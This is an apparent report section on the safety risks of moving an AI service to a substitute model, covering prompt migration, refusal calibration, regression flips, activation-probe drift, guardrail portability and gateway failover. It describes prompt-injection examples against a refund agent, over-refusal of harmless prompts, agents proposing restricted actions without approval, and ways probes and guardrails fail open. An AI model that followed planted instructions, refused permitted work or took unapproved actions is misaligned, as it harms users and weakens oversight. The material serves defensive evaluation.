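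Comparing the old model's system card with the substitute's is also difficult because providers run different tests. VentureBeat compared a robustness score of 0.963 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for a browser agent before its safeguards engaged. OpenAI's score implies a 3.7% failure rate, which makes GPT-5.5 look more than eight times as secure, but OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of task, while Anthropic's attacker adapted its methods across 129 browser environments. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no figure.

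Even the system card for a model's previous version can mislead about how the model behaves. GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998 on OpenAI's own measure, a failure rate of 0.2%, while the next model failed 3.7% of the time. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did.

A quick check of the substitute can mislead, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Larsen ran each harmful prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts produced a different verdict at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try agreed with the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. A team that tries each prompt once on the old model and once on the new will mistake some of this randomness for a change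 in safety.

A model's behavior can also depend on which service hosts it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's service or another host might give different results. A customer who used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter could learn something from that assessment, but CAISI hadn't tested that service.

Old test cases are more useful than old scores because the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were also the ones most likely to beat other models. An organisation that has kept the prompts that defeated its old model can try them on the substitute on the first day. Attacks do go out of date, however, and Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

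## Moving prompts to a different model

A system prompt is only text, so an organisation that has kept a copy can send it to a substitute model within minutes, but the substitute may respond to it differently. Developers usually test a prompt on one model and revise the wording, the order of the rules, the format or the examples until that model behaves as intended. The finished prompt may therefore omit rules the old model followed without being told, and repeat in capital letters rules it often missed.

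Suppose the online shop added the sentence "Do not follow instructions in customers' messages" to its prompt to stop planted instructions. The old model ignores those but still changes a delivery address when a customer asks, because it infers that the sentence doesn't cover ordinary requests. A more literal substitute may refuse to change the address, since the request is also an instruction in a message. Another substitute may give little weight to one line in a long prompt and follow a planted instruction to pay out $500.

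OpenAI similarly warns that existing prompts may not work at first with GPT-4.1, the model that replaced Claude in the State Department's chatbot. According to its prompting guide, which *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) quotes, this is because GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely than other models but is less likely to infer unstated rules.

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently two models can respond to the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 drafted response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial institution, choosing from five actions. Two of these, isolating a machine and restoring it, needed approval. Each model handled every incident once without the written policy and once with it. Adding the policy cut the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's from 36%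 to 87%. Most of the violations were proposals to restore a machine without approval. Mentioning restoration in a rule may have made Claude more likely to propose it, though the experiment can't show the cause.

Other switches change much less. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models kept to their rules under pressure 93.8% to 97.1% of the time. Prompts for ordinary tasks often work on a new model too. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that prompts tuned on one model to solve chess puzzles helped another model in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4%. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one from Qwen 2.5 32B failed on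 all five other models.

### How two companies moved their prompts

Tursio sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database operations. It built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI announced GPT-4-32k's retirement. OpenAI then retired GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice, and Tursio settled on GPT-4.1.

With the old prompts unchanged, the tool passed all its regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models invented column names and misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.1 sometimes left results unsorted when a question mentioned "the last three months", because it had no instruction to sort them. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that the software couldn't parse.

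Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters had a few short sentences and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format and added eight rules, including what to return when there were no filters. GPT-4.1 passed every test with prompts rewritten this way.

For later moves, Tursio built a test bed of 110 questions from real customer use. The hardest ones leave something unstated or caused failures in an earlier migration. Engineers run the test bed on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail using the provider's guide, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the product's regression tests. If any of those fail, they extend the test bed and start again. Tripathi and colleagues report that the first migration took a couple of months and that this method cuts the time to a couple of weeks. Some of the saving may come from practice. Two weeks is still a long time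 to run a refund agent on an untested prompt after a cutoff.

Verint, which makes software for customer-service centres, had to choose a new model as well as adapt a prompt. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe six steps:

1. Shortlist models that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
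2. Drop any that can't produce the output format the software needs.
3. Count how often each model replies "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop models that are slower, less correct or much more likely to give no answer.
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the prompt if necessary and test again.
6. Choose the models that cover every region and type of input at the best price and quality.

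Step 3 relies on an AI judge, so Verint first measured how often the judge makes mistakes. Three employees graded a sample of answers from an internal customer-service test. The judge had accepted 37 of the 40 answers they graded correct and 5 of the 14 they graded wrong. Verint's method starts with no assumption about the judge's accuracy, so it adds one to the number accepted and two to the total before calculating each rate. This gives an estimated acceptance rate of 38/42 = 90.5% for correct answers and 6/16 = 37.5% for wrong ones.

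Bayes' theorem converts these rates into the chance that an answer is right. If half the answers are right, an answer the judge accepts is right with probability 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375), or about 71%, and one it rejects is right with probability 13%. Verint repeated the calculation with many plausible error rates to get a range for the true difference between two models. This keeps a team from choosing a model because of a small lead that the judge's errors could explain.

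Two OpenAI open-weight models failed at step 2 because they didn't produce the required format consistently. Verint then dropped three models that it couldn't confidently call better than the old one, and another because it was slow. It chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files. On the internal test, Qwen's share of correct answers was about 9.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2), and it answered "I don't know" 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku improved correctness even more, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region.

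Verint also tried to improve its old prompt for use with Nova 2 Lite. Staff rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice, and also tried Amazon's automatic tool and MIPROv2, a program that searches for better prompts by trial and error. None of the new prompts clearly beat the original on both test sets. Amazon's tool reduced correctness on one set by 3.3 points. MIPROv2 improved the internal results, but one of its prompts raised the "I don't know" rate from 2.1% to 7.5%. Verint's original prompt may have carried over better than Tursio's because it already spelled out the format and told the model to use only the supplied sources.

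Both companies tested task quality rather than safety in any broad sense. Verint's method comes closer to testing safety because it treats "I don't know" as better than a confident wrong answer, which is part of being honest about results. But neither company's published tests include harmful requests, planted instructions or users who try to argue the model out of a limit. A shop that copied either method would learn whether its agent finds the right order, but not whether a customer can trick it into giving a refund.

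### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

When a substitute model refuses too little, a stricter prompt helps only if the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate this ability from a model's general willingness to refuse.

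The calculation needs two numbers. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and larger shares give larger values. Then:

- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

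Suppose the shop's old model refuses 95% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Since z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.10) about −1.28, d′ is 2.93 and c is −0.18. Suppose a substitute has the same d′ but a c of 0.52 under the shop's prompt. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.94 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −1.98. The substitute therefore refuses about 83% of unsafe requests and 2% of safe ones.

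| | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.93 | −0.18 | 95% | 10% |
| Substitute | 2.93 | 0.52 | 83% | 2% |

If the model complies with whatever it doesn't refuse, harmful compliance rises from 5% to 17%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts and tested them on 13 models. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly where possible or refusing anything unsafe, at three levels of clarity. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under those that stressed answering. The average criterion c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.55 under the answering prompts and 0.30 under the refusal prompts. For a model with average discriminability (d′ of about 2.37), that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from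 4% to 7%.

More detailed prompts had a similar effect. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.36 with explicit ones that also told the model what to do when unsure. Discriminability barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Stricter or clearer prompts therefore mostly traded one kind of error for the other.

Discriminability differed far more between models. On the same 850 requests, Gemma 4 31B had a d′ of 3.02 and Llama 3.1 8B had 1.79. If errors were equally common on safe and unsafe requests, Gemma would get about 7% of each wrong and Llama about 19%. A strict enough prompt could bring Llama's failures on unsafe requests down to 7%, but Llama would then refuse about 39% of safe ones. The shop would need a better model or a separate guardrail to avoid this tradeoff.

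The experiment varied prompts within each model and didn't test a forced switch, in which an organisation takes a prompt it adjusted for one model and uses it with another. It still suggests that such a switch would change how much a service refuses, because c varied more with the model than with the kind of prompt.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests. Llama 3.1 8B classified the answers, and its final labels matched one person's on 69% of a sample from those three models. Clarifying questions and safe alternatives also count as failures to refuse, so the non-refusal rate for unsafe requests overstates the harm.

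### Failures that an average hides

A substitute can have the same overall score as the old model and still fail in new places. Suppose the shop has 1,000 safety cases and each model passes 950 of them, but the new model fails 45 cases that the old one passed:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 905 | 45 |
| Old model failed | 45 | 5 |

The pass rate is 95% before and after the switch, but the new model fails 45 cases that the old one passed. This example isn't extreme, because if the two models' failures were unrelated, the new one would fail 5% of the 950 cases that the old one passed, or about 47. The 45 new successes don't cancel the losses, because staff may already watch for the old failures, but nobody expects the new ones. One of the new failures might involve a planted instruction that lets anyone claim a refund.

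Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured negative flips in image-recognition models as a share of all cases, which would be 4.5% here. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language models and found that at least 1.98% of cases were negative flips in every upgrade it tested, while average accuracy rose by only 1.4%. Changing to a model with a different design often caused more negative flips than moving to a larger version of the same model.

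More recent models still show the problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of small open-weight models, each pair from one family, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy rose in four of the five pairs, but the newer models got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions the older ones had answered correctly. Qwen 2.5 scored 8.2 points higher than Qwen 2. It correctly answered about 520 questions that Qwen 2 had got wrong, but it got wrong 274 of the 999 that Qwen 2 had answered correctly.

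Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. To separate chance from real change, Cacioli (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) asked each model 2,000 questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Cacioli calculated that asking each question three times would give fairly reliable results.

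These experiments measured knowledge and reasoning within model families, so they can't give a rate for safety cases after a change of provider. *RefusalBench* (2026) did test safety, though again with one provider, by giving 141 biology research prompts to three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, but version 4.7 refused 23 more, 21 of them harmless. The higher total alone could be mistaken for better protection, but the model had become no better at catching harmful requests.

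To find negative flips after a cutoff, the shop needs the old model's saved result for each case. It can't identify the 45 lost protections from the 95% figure alone. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best everywhere. They also tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which is impossible after access ends.

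### Automatic prompt adaptation

Software can rewrite a prompt for a new model without much human work. A typical program runs the prompt on a batch of test cases, has a language model explain the failures, and rewrites the prompt to fix them. It repeats this for several rounds and keeps the best version.

Rewriting a prompt for a new model can delete instructions that still helped. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) call this instruction loss in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*. They moved prompts tuned for GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. On questions about a table of penguins, the old prompt scored 95.8% unchanged, but 15 rounds of standard optimisation reduced that to 92.3%.

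The remedy is to have a model examine the successes too, and list the parts of the prompt to keep. This raised the penguin score to 98.0% and beat the standard method on the other four tasks. It needed about 2,800 to 9,000 model calls per task. Many companies could afford that, but an overloaded provider might ration calls after a large cutoff.

The five tasks tested reasoning, and the method would probably preserve safety instructions less well. Suppose the shop's prompt has a sentence about forged messages from the payment service. If no test case contains a forged message, deleting the sentence won't change the test results, so the program may drop it. Rules against rare attacks are the easiest to lose this way, so the shop needs at least one test case for every safety rule in its prompt.

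An automatic rewriter can also make a service more helpful by weakening its limits. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a program that edits safety prompts and rejects any change that increases unsafe behaviour in its tests. Over seven rounds on Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted two changes, which together reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero. It rejected two others that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%, and a separate check blocked four proposals because their wording weakened safety. The tests had only about 90 cases, so 1.1% was a single case. The program also improved a prompt for a single model, so these results don't show how well it would work when moving a prompt to another.

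A rule that software can check exactly doesn't have to depend on the prompt. Barbieri and colleagues passed both models' incident plans through a fixed program that deleted any restricted action that lacked approval. It removed 466 such actions without removing useful steps the human analysts had also taken. The shop could put its thirty-day limit in the code that pays refunds, where it would apply whichever model requested the payment. Such code can't judge whether a customer's message is a threat or a joke, so the shop still has to rely on the new model or a guardrail for that.

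## Moving guardrails and monitors to a different model

Whether a guardrail still works after a change of model depends on what it examines. A text guardrail examines the messages sent to a model or the model's replies, so it can work with any model. A probe examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a message, so it works only with the model it was built for or, at best, a closely related one.

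### What text guardrails and probes lose in a switch

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers. A typical probe takes one list from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the probe flags the message. Developers fit the weights to messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. According to Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), probes cost less than a separate model that reads the text, add little delay and can use information that never appears in the text.

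Only whoever runs a model can read its activations. The online shop could not have attached a probe to its hosted model, and it can't attach one to another provider's closed model. A provider may run its own probes, but its customers lose those along with its other safeguards. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can build a probe, but the probe depends on the model's architecture. If a new model's layers produce longer or shorter lists of numbers, the probe's weights no longer line up with them. This can happen even between successive versions, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. Even if two separately trained models produce lists of the same length, a number in a given position won't mean the same thing in both.

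| Change of model | Text guardrail | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| New version with the same architecture, on the organisation's own machines | Still works, but the replies it checks may change | Still runs, but its scores may shift |
| Open-weight model with a different architecture | The same | The organisation must train a new one |
| Closed model from a provider | The same, unless the lost provider also ran the guardrail | Impossible |

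### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Developers often set a probe's threshold by choosing a false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the probe flags. When the model changes, the same message produces different activations and gets a different score. If the threshold stays the same, the probe may flag a very different share of messages.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless messages follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 1% of such scores exceed 2.326, so the developers set the threshold there. Suppose also that harmful messages score 3 on average, with the same spread. If an update to the model adds an amount d to every score, then:

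- harmless messages flagged: 1 − Φ(2.326 − d)
- harmful messages flagged: 1 − Φ(2.326 − 3 − d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If every score rises by 1.3, the probe flags 1 − Φ(1.026) of harmless messages, or about 15%. If every score falls by 0.5, it flags 1 − Φ(2.826), or about 0.24%.

| | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
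| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a detector ranks messages. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same even if the existing threshold no longer works as intended.

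A guardrail fails closed when it blocks too much and fails open when it lets too much through. A shop that runs its own open-weight model might receive 10,000 harmless messages a day. If moving its probe to a different model raised false alarms from 100 a day to about 1,500, staff would soon notice. If the move instead reduced false alarms to 24 a day, it would look like an improvement, while the share of harmful messages that get past the probe would grow from 25% to 43%.

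### Tests on real model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often probes fail after a model update. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a related version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates to public models, including versions of Mistral, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. They counted a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by half or more.

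Probes failed closed in ten tests, failed open in one and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral 7B's base version, which only continues a text, was replaced by the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that test and changed by no more than that in any other, so a check based only on a drop in AUROC would have passed all 18.

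Unlike the scores in the example, real scores don't all move by the same amount, but the example captures most of what happened. In the second half of the study, Shire and Kim tried to reproduce each change in the false-positive rate using only the new average and spread of the harmless scores. They came within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 measurements. Using the average alone, they came that close in 46.

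Eight of the ten cases of failing closed came from nine tests that mostly compared a base model with its instruction-following version. A live service would rarely make that change. The other nine tests mostly started from models that already followed instructions, and the probe failed in only three of them. The two groups also differed in how they presented prompts to the models, so the kind of update may not explain the gap. Four tests in the second group come closest to an ordinary upgrade:

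| Upgrade of an instruction-following model | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 7B to Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

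After the Mistral upgrade, the probe caught just over a third of harmful prompts, down from about three-quarters. One case can't show how often upgrades make probes fail open, and the direction of failure seems to depend on how the probe works. These probes averaged the activations over the user's whole message. Probes that used only the activations at the end of the prompt failed open after the Llama and Qwen upgrades too.

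The steady result for Phi was misleading. After the upgrade, the probe flagged ordinary messages at almost the same rate, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding prompts. A customer who asks how to kill a wasps' nest would be more likely to have the question flagged.

An organisation that adopts an open-weight model may also fine-tune it, which can disturb a probe as much as an upgrade does. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety examples. After the general training, the probe on the worst-affected layer flagged 1.6 times its target share of harmless prompts. After the same number of steps on one set of safety examples, it flagged 21 times its target. Each figure comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the region of the activations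 that the probe classifies as harmful.

Duan had also found fine-tuning risky, but by a different measure. In tests on two models, fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to cut running costs, did so in at most 3.3% of cases. Shire and Kim could not explain why fine-tuning lowered AUROC much less in their models than in Duan's.

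### Resetting the threshold

An organisation can repair a drifting threshold if it has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the old one. It runs them through the new model, scores them with the old probe and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold falls near the tenth-highest score. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble the service's real traffic.

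Testing the probe on harmless prompts doesn't measure how well it still detects harmful ones. Suppose that in the worked example the update raises harmless scores by 1.3 but harmful scores by only 0.8. The new threshold is 1.3 + 2.326 = 3.626, and harmful messages now score 3.8 on average. The probe again flags 1% of harmless messages, but it catches 57% of harmful ones instead of 75%.

Something similar happened in the Mistral test with the largest rise. The probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% afterwards with the old threshold, because it was flagging so many prompts of every kind. Resetting the threshold reduced that to 35.1%, slightly below the original rate. After the other updates, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. To find out whether detection has fallen, an organisation has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model as well.

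Stored harmless prompts are also better at revealing a probe that blocks too much than one that blocks too little. A probe that works as intended flags an average of ten in 1,000 fresh harmless prompts. It would flag 20 or more by chance well under 1% of the time, but five or fewer about 7% of the time, so a halved rate is weaker evidence of a fault than a doubled one.

Duan tried another repair, which uses unlabelled prompts to map the new model's activations back onto the old model's. Judged by AUROC, it worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tested two versions of this mapping in 27 cases. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other.

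Retraining the probe takes more work but is more dependable. Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If the new open-weight model has a different architecture, retraining is the only option. Shire and Kim used 4,000 labelled prompts for each probe, and an organisation that keeps such a collection can reuse it to train a probe on any model whose activations it can read.

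Shire and Kim's study tested only updates within a single line of models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, so applying its results to a change of provider is extrapolation. A probe usually has to be rebuilt from scratch after such a change. Many text guardrails also compare a score with a threshold, and their scores could plausibly drift too, but the cause would be a change in the text they check.

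### Checking a new model's replies

A text guardrail that checks only customers' messages gives the same verdicts whichever model answers, because the messages are the same. A guardrail that checks replies may let more harm through after the switch, even if it is just as accurate on the new model's text, because the new model may give more unsafe replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that, of four models given the same Chinese safety questions, Qwen3.5-397B gave unsafe answers 11.06% of the time and Kimi K2.5 28.43%. If a guardrail caught 80% of each model's unsafe answers, the ones it missed would make up 2.2% of all Qwen's answers and 5.7% of Kimi's.

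The guardrail may also become less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term "model shift" for cases where a safety classifier validated on one model's replies does worse on another's. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guardrails on ten models' replies to attempted jailbreaks. They used the F1 score, which balances the share of harmful replies that a guardrail catches against the share of its flags that are correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on replies from Llama 2 and 91.2 on replies from Starling. Liu and colleagues think guardrails generalise better when developers train them on replies from several models. WildGuard, which was trained this way, scored from 80.0 to 94.5.

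Some of this variation probably arises because the F1 score depends on the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of all replies are harmful, its F1 score is 90. If only a tenth are harmful, half of its flags are wrong and the score drops to 64, even though its error rates haven't changed. Eight of the nine guardrails scored lowest on Llama 2, as one would expect if Llama 2 rarely gave a harmful reply.

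*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how the style of a reply affects safety classifiers. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles, and a human check found the rewriting almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. When the replies read like stories, the classifier from the HarmBench test suite missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. With only 50 harmful replies, WildGuard's increase amounts to just five replies, but the HarmBench classifier's amounts to twelve. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly flagged 18% of the safe replies, up from 12%. Bullet points changed the share of missed replies by at most two percentage points.

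Models differ in their default style and in the mistakes they make. The shop's old model may have written two brisk sentences where the substitute writes four friendly paragraphs. If the old model sometimes granted late refunds, the shop may have added a rule that blocks the words "refund approved" after day thirty. A substitute that makes the same mistake but writes "your money is on its way" gets past the rule. The substitute might instead reveal another customer's address, which the shop may have no rule to block. False alarms can also increase. A model that explains its refusals might write "I can't help you threaten the courier", and a crude filter for threats would block the refusal.

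It is hard to predict which combinations of model and guardrail will cause trouble. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails by adding harmless reference documents to the text they checked, as happens when a service looks up information before answering. The documents changed an average of 8.4% of the guardrails' verdicts on replies, but the rate depended on which model had written the reply. Compared with other models' replies, those from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changed verdicts when Llama Guard 2 or Llama Guard 4 was the guardrail, and the most when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was. An organisation therefore has to test its guardrail on replies from the substitute model it plans to use.

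### Replacing the guardrail itself

If the lost provider also ran the text guardrail, the organisation must replace the model and the guardrail at the same time. Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a new guardrail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them written for the study and the rest from public collections. For the nine guardrails whose results Young lists separately, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

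Some of these drops are misleading, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless. Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates it would have scored about 27% on the new prompts, close to its actual 24.8%, so the mix of prompts explains almost all of its 26-point drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 83%, so most of its drop is real. Its developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, though Young could not confirm this. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it started at 56.2%, close to chance.

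Two of the guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of their responses. If the surrounding software treats anything other than the word "unsafe" as approval, it will let those prompts through. Young also tested seven instruction templates. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across them, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. A company that gives its new guardrail the old one's instructions may therefore lose accuracy.

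An organisation that trains its own guardrail can rebuild it on a different base model. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe StreamGuard in *Predict, Don't React*. This guardrail checks a reply while the model is still writing it and estimates how harmful the rest is likely to be. To create the training labels, they had four models write 16 possible continuations of each partial reply, then averaged the harm scores that an existing guardrail gave those continuations. They trained Llama models on these labels, then reused them to train Gemma and Qwen models. A Gemma version with 1 billion parameters missed 3.5% of unsafe replies, compared with 5.5% for a Llama version of the same size.

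The labels remain useful after a guardrail's base model is gone. But Kavumba and colleagues changed the model inside the guardrail, not the model whose replies it checks, so their experiment doesn't show how well a guardrail works on replies from an unfamiliar model. They found that labels based on four models' continuations worked slightly better than labels based on one model's, with average F1 scores on replies of 81.9 and 80.4 to 80.9 respectively. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that varied training data helps.

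A guardrail that checks replies as they appear must also keep up with the model. The guardrails that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is at most a tenth of the time Llama 3 70B needs to produce one token, but up to 97% of the time the smaller Llama 3 8B needs. An organisation that falls back on a small, fast model could lose nearly all of the spare time between tokens, and customers might see unsafe text before the guardrail can stop it.

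## Automatic failover and silent substitution

After an outage or a cutoff, routing software often switches to a substitute before anyone at the organisation knows something is wrong. This automatic switch is called failover. It usually happens in a gateway, a program that connects an application to several providers and translates requests between their formats. Customers may get answers almost as fast as before, and the only record of the switch may be a line in a log.

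### One request through a gateway

Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on Claude and keeps a Gemini model as a backup. A customer who has been discussing a late parcel writes "Yes, please go ahead." The shop's software sends the gateway the whole conversation, the system prompt and the tool descriptions in Anthropic's format, but Claude doesn't answer.

| Step | What the gateway does | Safety information at risk |
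|---|---|---|
| Error | Receives an error code from Claude, or nothing in time | The reason for the failure, if the gateway treats a rejected request like an outage |
| Retry | Waits and tries Claude again | None, but the customer waits |
| Choice | Takes the next model on a list | The first model's training and its provider's safeguards |
| Translation | Rewrites the request in Google's format | Earlier messages, system instructions, error flags and safety settings |
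| Reply | Converts Gemini's answer back to Anthropic's format | Parts of the answer, and the name of the model that gave it |

A gateway should wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random amount, so that its waiting requests don't all return at once. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, used this rule:

wait = min(30, 2^a + u) seconds

Here a is 0 before the first retry and rises by one with each retry, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The first five waits total 31 to 36 seconds.

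An earlier version of Pandey and Singh's software waited exactly two seconds before each retry. In one test, 100 conversations failed over at once to a Gemini account with a limit of 15 requests a minute. The software resent the rejected requests together every two seconds, at up to 3,000 a minute, until the system crashed. Pandey and Singh credit the new waiting rule with stopping the crashes, but they also dropped Gemini from the final test. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need almost seven minutes under any waiting rule.

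### When earlier messages go missing

Pandey and Singh built ContinuityBench to test whether a conversation survives failover. They generated 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. In each, the user states a fact, such as a favourite cuisine or a passcode, talks about other things, and finally asks the model to recall the fact. The test software simulates a failure of GPT-4o-mini at that last question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes over.

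The study compared two gateways, one that forwarded the entire conversation and one that forwarded only the user's last message. Over five runs, Claude recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%) with the first gateway and in none with the second. The typical delay was about the same for both. In the first gateway's six failures, Claude had received the whole conversation but left out a detail, such as the day in a date. All five runs used the same 150 conversations, so the results are weaker evidence than 750 different conversations would be.

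The zero doesn't apply to the gateways people use. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which makes a gateway, and they built the losing system themselves. They call its method the industry standard, but their survey of rival products reports that LiteLLM forwards the identical request and Portkey forwards the same payload. If the application includes the whole conversation in every request, as the shop's does, those gateways will pass it on. The conversation history is more at risk when the provider stores it and the application sends only each new message.

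A gateway that stores conversations itself can also mix them up. An early version of the test software kept every conversation in one shared store. When 100 conversations ran at once, messages from some appeared in others, and the success rate fell to about 28%. In the shop, the same fault could show one customer's address to another.

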